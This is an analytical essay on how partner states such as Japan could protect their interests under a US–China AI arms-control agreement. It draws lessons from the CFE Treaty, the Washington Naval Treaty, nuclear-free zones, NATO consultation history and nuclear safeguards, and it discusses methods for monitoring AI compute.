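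When the ceilings took effect in November 1995, Russia met its overall limits but exceeded the one for the flanks, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. At a conference in May 1996, the other parties kept the ceilings but shrank the zone, instead of insisting that Russia comply. They removed the Russian regions of Pskov, Volgograd, Rostov and Astrakhan, and gave Russia until May 1999 to comply in the rest of the zone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that this weakened the effective ceilings in the removed areas. Pskov borders Estonia and Latvia, which had no vote on the change because they had not joined the treaty.

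A further revision in 1999 replaced the zones with limits for individual countries, according to RFE/RL. NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and eight months later invaded Georgia, which had been part of the flank zone. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023. The United States and nearly all its allies then suspended their participation, according to the list in doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

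It is hard to tell how many tanks the flank limits kept away from Norway or Turkey, because the Russian army was shrinking quickly in the 1990s for lack of money. The history shows more clearly that such a ceiling restricts where a great power may keep its army on its own soil, and that it is most restrictive where the country's generals want more troops. Russia's neighbours could have refused to redraw the flank zone in 1996, but Russia might then have suspended the treaty that year instead of in 2007.

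### A freeze on Pacific islands

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60 percent as much. Japanese admirals had wanted 70 percent. In return for Japan accepting the smaller fleet, the Americans and British promised not to turn their Pacific islands into bases against it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

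That promise is Article XIX. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists the places where fortifications and naval bases had to stay as they were:

- American islands in the Pacific, including the Aleutians but excluding Hawaii and the islands close to the American mainland, the rest of Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone
- Hong Kong and British islands in the Pacific east of 110° longitude, excluding Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada
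- Japan's outlying islands, among them the Kuriles, Okinawa and Taiwan

At these places the three governments could replace worn-out guns, but could not open new bases, enlarge repair yards or strengthen coastal defences.

Repair yards mattered because battleships needed them constantly. Suppose that a fleet lost a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 nautical miles between it and a full dockyard. Manila is about 4,600 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor, so an American fleet arriving there would have 54 percent of its strength left:

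- 525,000 × 0.54 = 283,500 tons, against Japan's 315,000

On that assumption, Japan would have been the stronger side in Philippine waters even if the United States had sent every battleship it owned. With a large dockyard at Manila, the Americans could have made up most of the difference.

This left the Philippines and Guam worse off. A January 1922 cable, preserved in Papers Past's *Arms Conference*, named both as American possessions under the freeze. Britain's Hong Kong was in a similar position. The history site Weapons and Warfare says the treaty article was meant to create a "zone of peace" but also made Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific.

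Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which each had a delegate at Washington, were exempt from the freeze. The Philippines had no delegate and was not exempt. There were also military reasons for the difference, since a dockyard in Sydney would have worried Japan much less than one in Manila. The choice of 110° east as the boundary also looks deliberate. Singapore lies west of it, at about 104°, so Britain could still build the large naval base that it went on to build there.

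Japan captured Guam in December 1941 and had taken the Philippines by the following May. Article XIX was only partly to blame. The treaty had lapsed five years before, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for harbour works at Guam in 1939, and Singapore fell despite having a base. But for more than a decade the article prohibited the preparations that might have made an attack on the Philippines look too difficult.

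### Promises to nuclear-free zones

The members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone promise not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. In exchange, they ask the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) to sign a separate protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them.

Latin America has had the most success. Its governments began work on the Treaty of Tlatelolco after the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and opened it for signature in 1967. All five nuclear powers had ratified the protocol by 1979, and the treaty now has 33 members (OPANAL, 2026).

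Their promise has gaps. The United States declared that it would reconsider its commitment if a member attacked with the help of a nuclear power. In 1982 British warships sailed for the Falkland Islands with nuclear depth charges aboard. The British defence ministry admitted this in 2003 but said the weapons never entered waters covered by the treaty. Argentina could not check this at the time, because navies do not say which ships carry nuclear weapons.

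Southeast Asia has had much less success. Ten states, all of them members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) then or within a few years, signed the Treaty of Bangkok in December 1995. None of the five powers has signed its protocol. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* lists three of their objections:

- The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which stretch up to 200 nautical miles or more from shore. In the South China Sea nobody agrees where these begin and end.
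- It might restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships.
- The protocol would forbid the powers to fire nuclear weapons *from* the zone at targets outside it.

This last demand goes well beyond protecting Southeast Asians. It would prevent an American submarine in the South China Sea from launching a missile at North Korea, for example.

For years ASEAN wanted all five powers to sign together. In July 2023 it agreed to explore letting each sign alone if it confirmed in writing beforehand that it would attach no reservations. Malaysia's foreign minister said in July 2025 that China and Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty, according to The Daily Star's *Nuclear weapon-free zone*. DW's *Will nuclear powers help keep nukes out of Southeast Asia?* (2025) suggests that these three countries could use the treaty as a diplomatic lever, and a signature that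 required little of them would certainly serve that purpose. But in a statement from their May 2026 summit, ASEAN's leaders were still inviting any willing power to come forward (ASEAN, 2026). Later that year Cambodia's ambassador to the UN again welcomed some powers' readiness to sign, according to the Bulgarian news site Novinata.bg, but no signature appears to have followed.

The two regions differ mostly in how much nuclear powers give up by promising not to use nuclear weapons there. Nuclear powers have fought in Latin America since 1962, but never against an opponent with nuclear weapons, so they gave up very little by making the promise. The seas of Southeast Asia lie between rival fleets, so the same promise would give up more there. A partner state should therefore expect such a promise to be hardest to obtain where it would be most valuable.

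### A ceiling on chips

The MIRI draft treaty protects no region, so a partner state would have to write its own terms. It could model them on the flank limits by capping the number of AI chips in a given area. Japan, for example, might ask for a cap on the chips in data centres along China's eastern coast.

Counting chips would be the easiest part of verifying a regional ceiling. Inspectors would add up the chips in each building, weighted by speed, so one new chip might count as several H100s. Large data centres are hard to hide because tens of thousands of chips draw tens of megawatts and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Japan could watch for new buildings from outside, but it would need a right of entry to know what was in them.

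The difficulty is that chips, unlike tanks, are as dangerous to Japan from Xinjiang as from Shanghai, so a Chinese company could comply by moving its servers west. Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is about 3,300 km from Shanghai, and signals travel through optical fibre at around 200,000 km a second:

- 2 × 3,300 ÷ 200,000 = 0.033 seconds for a signal to go there and back

A model that writes fifty tokens a second takes 0.02 seconds per token. The extra delay for a hacker in Shanghai would therefore be less than the time it takes to write two tokens, or perhaps three if the cable took a winding route. Since 2022 the Chinese government has already been encouraging companies to build data centres in the west of the country, where electricity is cheaper. Beijing could agree to a coastal ceiling without giving up much, and Tokyo would gain almost nothing from it.

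Japan might also have to accept a ceiling of its own, as Norway and Turkey did. The chips for its Noetra project would then count against that ceiling. Japan would be giving up capacity, while China would only have to move its own to another part of the country.

A regional ceiling makes more sense for a country that hosts other people's chips. Malaysia could cap the computing power that foreign companies control on its territory. Its officials could enter the data centres, read the contracts and cut off the electricity. Companies would try to evade the cap through local subsidiaries and middlemen, so officials would have to find out who really used the chips. The cap would keep Malaysia from becoming the place where others broke the agreement, which matters to Malaysians because the MIRI draft permits military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

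A regional cap should not copy the CFE Treaty's rule on temporary deployments, which required a state sending extra tanks to the flanks to notify the others no later than the start of the deployment. Tanks take days to arrive and are still there when inspectors come, but a large data centre could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, possibly before the other states had read the notice.

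### When the machine has to be nearby

Distance from computing hardware matters again once someone cuts the cables or jams the radio links. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would try to do this immediately. A drone that lost contact with its operator would have to rely on its onboard chip, and troops on a small island would need local servers to keep using a large model.

Nine H100s have enough memory to hold DeepSeek-R1, with a little room to spare. They draw about 6.3 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply, and fit in a corner of a shipping container. The chips in a drone are smaller still. To exclude such systems, a ceiling on local computing would have to be lower than the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised, and no inspector could be confident of finding a container on a military base.

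So even where location matters, chips are the wrong thing to count. Negotiators could instead follow Article XIX, which limited the docks and coastal guns on the islands and left the ships to other articles. For AI, that would mean limiting the equipment that goes with the chips, such as armed drones, the ships and hangars that house them, and buildings hardened against attack.

### A ban on military deployments

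A ban might cover armed drones above a certain weight on the islands between Kyushu and Taiwan, or in the waters around them. Satellites and patrol aircraft could be used to count the larger drones at their bases, and Japan could do much of this counting without anyone's permission.

Outsiders could not check a ban that covered only *autonomous* drones, meaning those that can choose and attack a target without human approval. A software update could remove the need for a pilot's approval without any visible change to the drone. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit has the same weakness. A ban that outsiders could check would have to cover every drone of a given type, including those that a human still controls, which armed forces would be reluctant to give up.

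Small drones would evade even this. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 of them in trucks and launched them beside Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. A fishing fleet could carry far more drones. Governments could also relabel armed drones as coastguard or survey aircraft, much as Moscow relabelled its three divisions. Negotiators could use the CFE remedy and count every aircraft of the same type, whoever owned it.

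The more serious objection is that a ban limited to the islands would make them less safe. It would not cover China's mainland bases, just as Article XIX did not cover Japan's home islands, and Taiwan is only about 130 km from the mainland at the closest point. American commanders have talked openly of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to stop an invasion, and a ban would remove many of those drones and the bases for them. The Philippines and Guam would again be more exposed because of a limit that others had found convenient.

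Extending the ban to China's coastal provinces would fix this in principle, but Beijing would have to accept foreign limits on its forces on its own soil, opposite the place where it most wants them. Russia never reconciled itself to limits of that kind, even though it had agreed to them.

### A pledge to spare civilian systems

Another option is to base the protection on a list of targets instead of the location of the attacker's computers. Under a pledge modelled on the nuclear protocols, the United States and China would promise not to use AI-enabled cyber operations against the power grids, hospitals, water systems and ports of the states in a zone. The pledge would cover an attack on a power station in Japan, for example, wherever the attacker's data centre was.

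Akiyama (2026), in *Imagining a Future Arms Control and Disarmament Regime in Asia*, offers some support for this approach. He thinks numerical limits like those between Washington and Moscow are unlikely in Asia for the foreseeable future, and recommends constraints on behaviour instead, including ones that span nuclear, cyber and other fields. His subject is nuclear risk, but his reasons apply fairly well to AI. Asia has several rival powers, they are secretive about their forces, and the most dangerous technologies are hard to count.

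Under a pledge, inspectors could count only breaches. The companies that run the listed systems would have to detect an intrusion, and Japanese investigators would then have to trace it. AI developers could sometimes help, as Anthropic did when it discovered the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its service. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on private servers would leave no record with the developer.

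The pledge would be stronger if it covered all attacks on the listed systems, not only "AI-enabled" ones. A victim can often show that somebody broke in, but rarely whether a person or a model wrote the commands, so an accused government could always say that its hackers had worked by hand.

The pledge should also cover break-ins that disrupt nothing. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had entered critical infrastructure in the United States, including in Guam. China denied involvement. The intruders did no visible damage, but American officials believe they were preparing to do some in a future crisis. A pledge that banned only damage would allow such preparations.

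Governments have already made a similar promise. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyber operations in breach of international law, and the UN General Assembly endorsed their report. The promise is voluntary and names no particular systems. A binding pledge that listed the protected systems would make a breach easier to define, but not much easier to prove.

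If the list gave the network addresses of every hospital, attackers could use it to find targets. Naming categories of system would be safer, with a confidential register for settling disputes.

Southeast Asian governments might want to adapt the Bangkok demand that the nuclear powers resisted, by requiring that nobody launch cyberattacks from data centres inside the zone. This may be one of the more practical ideas for AI, because the host government controls the building and can order the operator to keep records. Attackers could move to another country, but the hosts would at least not be involved. Japan and ASEAN announced a partnership against AI threats at a summit in Manila in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles*. They could use it to draft common terms.

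Taiwan would be the hardest case. China would not sign a document that listed Taiwan as a state, and a list that left it out might look like permission to attack it. Negotiators could avoid the question by covering all civilian power grids in the western Pacific without naming governments. Beijing would probably notice that this included Taiwan, and by agreeing it would give up a weapon it might want in an invasion.

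Japan would face a milder form of the same problem, because American bases in Okinawa draw power from the civilian grid. Chinese planners could argue that the grid is a military target, and the United States might say the same about grids that supply Chinese bases. Japan could weaken that argument by giving the bases their own generators and cables before it asked for the pledge. This would take several years, but it would also keep the bases running if China broke the pledge.

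## Consultation and voting rights

When the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took Pskov out of the flank zone in 1996, neighbouring Estonia and Latvia had no say. Governments would have to revise an AI agreement more often than a treaty on tanks, because its thresholds would go out of date. A partner state therefore needs influence over later decisions as well as a good text at the start. That influence can take five forms, from weakest to strongest:

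| Right | What a partner can prevent | What the leading powers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Being informed** | Surprise, since it has time to prepare | Whatever they like |
| **Being consulted before each offer** | Harm that its patron had overlooked | Make the offer anyway |
| **Taking part without a vote** | Deals that nobody in the room challenges | Decide against its objections |
| **Voting** | Decisions on which the others are closely divided | Outvote it |
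| **Holding a veto** | Any decision that needs its consent | Leave the existing rules alone |

Even a veto would not fully protect a partner state, because better algorithms can make an existing training cap useless. Japan could use a veto to block a higher cap, but not to force the council to lower the existing one.

### Norway and Turkey in Vienna

On 30 October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The CIA's *Force Reduction Talks Begin* (1973), an intelligence report from four days earlier, lists eleven direct participants and eight special ones, including Norway, Denmark, Greece and Turkey. The special participants could speak and circulate papers but took no part in decisions.

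NATO wanted the Soviet Union to begin by withdrawing a tank army of about 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks in return for the departure of 29,000 Americans. The Americans would go home across an ocean, while the Soviet troops would return to the Soviet Union, where Moscow could send them to the Norwegian or Turkish border. According to the CIA, Greece and Turkey wanted protection against such movements but refused to have their own forces included in the reductions. Norway and Denmark wanted the talks to cover their territory.

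The danger to the flank states depended on where Moscow sent the withdrawn troops. In 1972 NATO compared two studies of the threat to Greece and Turkey. The alliance's military headquarters assumed that a third of the withdrawn forces would move to the flanks. It expected a marginal increase in the threat from reductions of around 10 percent and a moderate one from reductions of 30 percent. The Turkish study assumed that more troops would go south and found a larger increase. A 1974 NATO paper reports doubts that Moscow would send more troops north, because Soviet forces already outnumbered those in northern Norway by almost five to one.

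Turkey asked its allies in 1973 for "parallelism" between the measures in Central Europe and those on the flanks. One delegation welcomed the idea in a NATO working paper. That October the allies agreed on a joint position, set out in NATO's *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973). They promised further study of a rule that would bar withdrawn Soviet forces from the military districts facing Norway and Turkey, but did not commit to proposing one.

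More usefully, the same document gave the flank states an equal place in the Ad Hoc Group, where the Western delegations in Vienna settled their tactics. The group decided by consensus, so although Norway had no vote in the talks themselves, it could hold up the Western position before the other side saw it. Every team that reported to NATO's council in Brussels had to include a flank state. If the allies could not settle a major dispute, they would suspend talks with the East on that topic, preferably for no more than a week.

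By June 1982 the flank states' demand was in a draft treaty, NATO's *MBFR* (1982). Article V would have barred withdrawn forces from going anywhere that their presence would reduce the security of the special participants, who would sign a separate protocol. These states would sit on the commission that judged compliance, and each new stage of reductions would depend on their being satisfied with the last. Every signatory of the treaty or protocol would have to ratify amendments, so Norway could have blocked any amendment, but it could not have proposed one and would have had no say in renewing the treaty after fifteen years. The allies left open which Soviet movements would breach Article V.

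The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty, largely because the two sides never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. So nobody tested the protection. But the flank states had kept their demand on the Western agenda for sixteen years, and in 1990 they won the flank ceilings in the treaty that followed.

The Vienna talks also showed that a request to seat one country can prompt a demand to seat another. Several NATO governments wanted Hungary to be a direct participant because Moscow might otherwise station withdrawn troops there. Moscow replied that Italy would then have to become one too, and both countries remained special participants.

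### Three days' notice

When NATO decided in December 1979 to base American missiles in Europe, its ministers also created "a special consultative body at a high level" to support the American negotiators (communiqué reprinted in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*). This body became the Special Consultative Group, which the United States chaired.

A British telegram, FCO's *INF* (1983), describes a meeting the group held in Brussels on 19 September 1983 to discuss three changes to the American position. Reagan had already set out the changes in letters to the allied leaders and to Nakasone, and his negotiators were due to present them in Geneva on 22 September. The Danish delegate doubted that the changes went far enough, and the Greek delegate had no instructions. With three days left, the group had little chance of changing anything, and Washington made the offer as planned.

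Partner states gain more from being consulted early than from sitting on a committee that is consulted late. The Wilson Center's *Alliance Problems Over INF* (1986) summarises cables from February 1986 in which the group's Canadian members described it as a place to air views, hear briefings and see new American positions just before the other side did. That same month, Japan, which had no seat in the group, helped to change Reagan's plan because his envoy had come to Tokyo while the plan was still tentative.

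West Germany had also influenced the September 1983 offer before the group met. One change in the offer was a promise to cut Pershing II ballistic missiles in proportion to cruise missiles. The American chairman, Richard Burt, explained that this answered a concern among the West German public that only the cruise missiles would be removed. But the American delegation did not want numerical ceilings for particular regions, partly because others might apply the idea outside Europe. A partner asking for a regional limit on AI is likely to meet the same worry about precedent.

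### Consent to host missiles

West Germany had influence because it was to host the Pershing missiles. *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (Zadra, 1989) gives the planned distribution: 108 Pershings and 96 cruise missiles for West Germany, and cruise missiles only for Britain (160), Italy (112), Belgium (48) and the Netherlands (48). The United States needed these governments' consent to deploy the missiles. According to Brookings (2016), the Soviet Union hoped public opposition in the five countries would stop the deployments.

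The Netherlands used its position to delay hosting missiles. In June 1984 its government said it would accept its share of the missiles only if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. The Soviet Union had 441 by then, so the Dutch agreed, but the 1987 treaty banned the missiles before any arrived. The delay spared the Netherlands from hosting them, though it doesn't seem to have restrained Moscow, which kept deploying SS-20s.

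Britain was asked to host more missiles but was less willing to refuse them. Barton, in *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, shows that it supported Reagan's proposal to scrap all missiles of this class despite deep misgivings from the start. Margaret Thatcher wanted the American missiles in Europe, so she could not credibly have threatened to turn them away.

The hosts and other European allies had their clearest effect in 1987. In April Gorbachev offered to remove shorter-range missiles from Europe as well, and Shultz was inclined to accept, but European governments slowed him down. After eight weeks of consultation, NATO's foreign ministers called for a ban on both classes everywhere, and the United States proposed it in Geneva five days later. This also suited Japan, because Gorbachev's offer had covered only Europe. West Germany held out until late August over its own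 72 older Pershings, which carried American warheads, but gave them up under American pressure.

The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) draws the lesson from 1979 that NATO should consult all its members equally and that the United States should "lead but listen". This is sensible advice for keeping an alliance together, but equal procedures would not have given Denmark as much influence as West Germany, because the United States needed less from Denmark.

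### Australia and the Indian Ocean

Between June 1977 and February 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union held four rounds of talks on limiting their naval forces in the Indian Ocean. Australia had no seat in these talks, although it has thousands of kilometres of coast on that ocean and relied on American protection under the ANZUS treaty. The Gulf states similarly had no seat in the later nuclear talks with Iran.

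Malcolm Fraser's government worried about the growing Soviet navy and wanted American ships to remain free to come to Australia's aid. It raised this with Washington directly, and at the ANZUS meeting of July 1977 the Americans accepted that any limits must be consistent with their allies' security.

Washington broke off the talks in early 1978 because Moscow was supporting Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, so no treaty ever had to reflect the assurance. If the two powers had frozen the number of their ships, American reinforcements might have been slower to arrive in a crisis, and Australia could have done little except object. Australia hosted important American communications and intelligence bases, but Fraser did not want to threaten them because he wanted more American involvement in the region.

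### A tenfold increase in the training cap

The two-member council in the MIRI draft gives partner states no formal say, because Scher and colleagues want changes to require the approval of only a few parties. To compare other arrangements, suppose that two years after signing, the council proposes to raise the training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies in both countries want better models for medicine, and both governments think safety research has advanced far enough.

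If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years of algorithmic progress. China's permitted models would therefore advance by about two years' worth of progress as soon as its developers finished new training runs, each of which would take just under three days in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Japan's developers could train better models too, but its power companies would need much longer than three days to strengthen their defences.

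**A duty to consult** would give Japan time to persuade Washington to veto a change that Japan could not block itself. The treaty might require 90 days' notice before any threshold rises, with a written explanation and a reply to each objection. For this to work, the duty would have to apply to the United States and China separately, before either had agreed to the proposal. Once both had agreed, consultation would probably resemble the meeting of September 1983. A country without a friendly government on the council, such as Kazakhstan, would gain less.

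**A regional impact assessment** would give Japan better arguments. Testers could not examine a model before it was trained, but they could examine older models of similar or greater ability. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after signing would achieve what took about 9 × 10²⁵ at signing, and the largest models from before the agreement would be on that scale or above it. Testers could measure how well those models broke into copies of Japanese industrial systems, but would find it much harder to predict how China would use such an ability. The two studies of the threat to Greece and Turkey differed on this kind of assumption, so Japan should have the right to attach its own estimate to the official one.

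A rotating regional seat is weaker than it sounds because each state would hold it only occasionally. If ten Asian and Pacific states shared a seat in two-year terms, Japan would hold it for two years in twenty. The rest of the time, Japan would depend on neighbours such as Indonesia, which might welcome a higher cap because it wants better models. Smaller groups of states with similar concerns would reduce this problem. China would probably want something in return, such as a seat for a friendly state.

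The seat's value also depends on the voting rule. If the council kept its consensus rule, any regional member could block any decision, including inspections, which neither leading power is likely to accept. If a simple majority were enough, the other members could outvote both the United States and China on their own AI programmes. A possible compromise would require the consent of both leading powers and a majority of the regional seats. With five regional seats, Japan's region would need two others to join it to block the tenfold increase.

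**A veto limited to changes that affect the region** would stop the increase, provided that a higher training cap counts as such a change. It probably should, since a model can be used against Japan from anywhere. But by the same reasoning it affects every other region. Suppose that there are five regions and that each has a 20 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others:

- If one objection is enough to block the increase, it passes with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.
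- If blocking it takes two objections, it passes with a probability of 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 74 percent.

The difference would be smaller if the regions tended to object to the same proposals. Still, the calculation suggests that blocking a change to global thresholds should require objections from at least two regions. A single region's veto would fit better when a change concerns only that region. For example, if the United States and China had promised to spare Japanese power grids, they should not be able to withdraw the promise without Japan's consent.

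### Slow to loosen, quick to tighten

The main argument against all these rights is that they slow decisions down. An AI agreement has to keep pace with the technology, and every government with a say can delay it, whether out of real concern or to extract a favour. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) gives two discouraging examples from military AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. At a 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final declaration, compared with more than 60 at each of the two earlier summits.

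These examples are only partly relevant. The United States and China did not sign in A Coruña, and a forum without the leading powers' support will struggle however it makes decisions. NATO's consultations in the spring of 1987 are a closer comparison, because a leading power wanted a deal and its allies held it up for eight weeks. If the council took that long to lower a training cap, better algorithms would raise what the cap allowed by about 18 percent if they improved threefold a year, or 32 percent if they improved sixfold. An agreement could survive that delay, but not the amendment rule in the 1982 draft treaty, which required every signatory to ratify. If ratification took three years, the cap would have lost most of its effect by then, even at the slower rate of improvement.

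Most urgent changes would tighten the rules, whereas partner states mainly need protection when the leading powers loosen them. The treaty could therefore let the council lower a threshold immediately and consult afterwards, but require notice and regional consent to raise one. A tighter rule would sometimes hurt partners, for instance by stopping a Japanese university's research, so they should be able to ask for a review. If the council quickly needed a larger model to defend against a new kind of cyberattack, it could grant an exception for that model without raising the cap for everyone.

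A veto would be more useful to partners with a further change: the cap could fall by two-thirds each year unless the council and the regions agreed to keep it unchanged. This would roughly offset threefold annual progress in algorithms, so Japan could preserve the original protection by withholding its consent to keeping the cap unchanged. It would work for about four years, until the cap reached 10²² FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could complete a run of that size in a week. The leading powers would also dislike a rule that shrank their own programmes by default.

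They might accept some of this because shutting partners out would also cause problems. Ariga argues that the United States cannot build military AI alone, and that its allies can use their place in the supply chain to shape the terms of cooperation. A Dutch or South Korean government with no say in the rules could be slow to admit inspectors or enforce export controls, which would delay the agreement longer than a 90-day notice period would. But this argument only supports including suppliers, and not a country like the Philippines, which might face more danger than the Netherlands and have far less to withhold.

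In 1973, Norway had little that Washington needed for the Vienna talks, and it owed its influence there to NATO's habit of deciding by consensus. Washington's Asian allies have no equivalent, because most of their defence treaties with the United States are separate. They could ask for a standing group to review American proposals on AI while they are still drafts. NATO created its Special Consultative Group on the day it asked five countries to take missiles, so the best time to ask would be when Washington wants a comparable concession, such as access for inspectors to chip factories in Japan and South Korea.

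## Checking compliance from the region

A vote on the training cap would not help Japan much if a Chinese company was already breaking the cap and only Washington knew. The MIRI draft requires large clusters of chips to be in monitored facilities, but the Council decides which other governments see the results. American officials might keep a violation quiet to protect a source, or to settle the matter privately with Beijing. A partner state therefore needs its own ways of finding out:

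- how many AI chips there are in and around its region, and where they are
- whether they are training new models or running existing ones
- whether companies have moved work into neighbouring countries to avoid limits at home

### Nuclear inspections and the states inspected

In 1967 the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required only states without nuclear weapons to open all their peaceful nuclear work to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). West Germany, Japan and others objected that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. By late that year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to a State Department history, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. On 2 December President Johnson offered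 to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the two offers helped bring the main industrial countries into the treaty.

The offer placed little burden on the United States. The agreement that put it into effect did not begin until December 1980, and it let Washington remove sites from the list. The IAEA at first chose three of the more than 200 listed sites for full inspection. Inspecting every eligible American and British site would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget, so Australia had suggested concentrating on advanced plants and those that mattered for international competition.

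Japan gained fairer treatment for its companies but no information about anyone's weapons. Under a similar offer for AI, the United States and China would open commercial data centres to inspection but not military ones, which worry Tokyo more. The offer would still reassure a Japanese developer that its competitors in Shenzhen faced the same inspections.

The Europeans also wanted control over how inspectors worked. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had been inspecting its members' plants for more than a decade, and its members did not want the IAEA to repeat the work. The *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, The Netherlands* (Centre for International Law, 1973) divided the job. Euratom collected reports from operators, kept central accounts and sent the IAEA a record of changes every month. The IAEA checked Euratom's findings, partly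 with its own measurements, but where possible its inspectors were to do this by observing Euratom's inspectors. They could do more than observe if the two agencies had agreed to it beforehand or if an urgent, unforeseeable need arose.

Euratom could object to individual IAEA inspectors, although repeated refusals would go to the IAEA's board. Euratom could also insist that the IAEA examine especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises. The European Commission (1979) described the talks on implementing these terms as lengthy and difficult, with "joint teams" among the solutions. The arrangement gave West Germany and its neighbours a large role in inspecting their own plants, but did not let them see plants in other countries.

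In November 1990, Argentina and Brazil, rivals that were not then members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set up a common nuclear accounting system and began inspecting each other's sites, according to NEI Magazine. The next year they created ABACC, a joint inspectorate that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) explains that a four-way agreement of December 1991 added joint inspections with the IAEA. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, has treated that agreement as politically equivalent to an additional protocol, which sets stricter inspection terms, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

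ABACC comes closest to what Japan needs, but it worked because Brazil and Argentina both wanted to end their rivalry. A Japanese-Chinese version would need the same willingness from the Chinese government. Euratom is easier to copy, because Japan and other partner states could begin inspecting their own data centres without China's permission.

### Methods available now

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 methods of monitoring AI hardware and enforcing limits on it by how ready they were in April 2026. The ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work, and secret government projects may be further ahead. These are the methods most relevant to a partner state:

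| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | What a partner could learn or do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade records | Available now | Roughly how many chips entered a country | Smuggling |
| Power and satellite data | Available now for large sites | Where big data centres are and when they are busy | Small sites escape notice |
| Cloud providers' records | Available now | Who rents chips, and for how long | Covers only rented chips |
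| On-site inspection | Available now | Whether the declared chips are there | Slow, and needs many inspectors |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who should have each chip | Unregistered chips |
| Timed location checks | Near-term | How far a chip can be from a given place | Cannot find hidden chips |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs research | How large a training run was | No working prototype |
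| Remote switch-off | Needs research, and politically speculative | Stop a chip after a violation | Few states would accept it |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | Block a run in advance | No prototype |

Power data work much better for large sites than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, yet the run took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. Even at a large site, electricity readings cannot show whether the computers are training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

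Software can help to identify training by combining power use with network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it recognised training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even 95 percent would leave inspectors with a lot to check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are hidden training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 percent of jobs of either kind:

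- it catches 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 of the hidden runs
- it wrongly flags 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 other jobs

About five out of six alarms would be false.

A company can also split a training run between data centres. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the sites that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can scale to frontier models. But if a Chinese company rented 150 H100s in each of five countries, it would control 750, and perhaps no government would notice. This is a good reason for partner states to pool their records.

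Timed location checks are cheap. A server sends a coded question that only one particular chip can answer, and measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 km away:

- 300,000 km a second × 0.005 seconds ÷ 2 = 750 km

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. An owner could delay a chip's reply to a server to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is still near its declared site in Osaka, but it cannot rule out hidden chips in Malaysia. To come close to ruling them out, governments would have to register every chip at the factory and check each one regularly.

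Most of the methods that need research would measure training runs without exposing their contents. An H100 chip already counts its operations, but its counters were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. By that estimate, if work began in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034.

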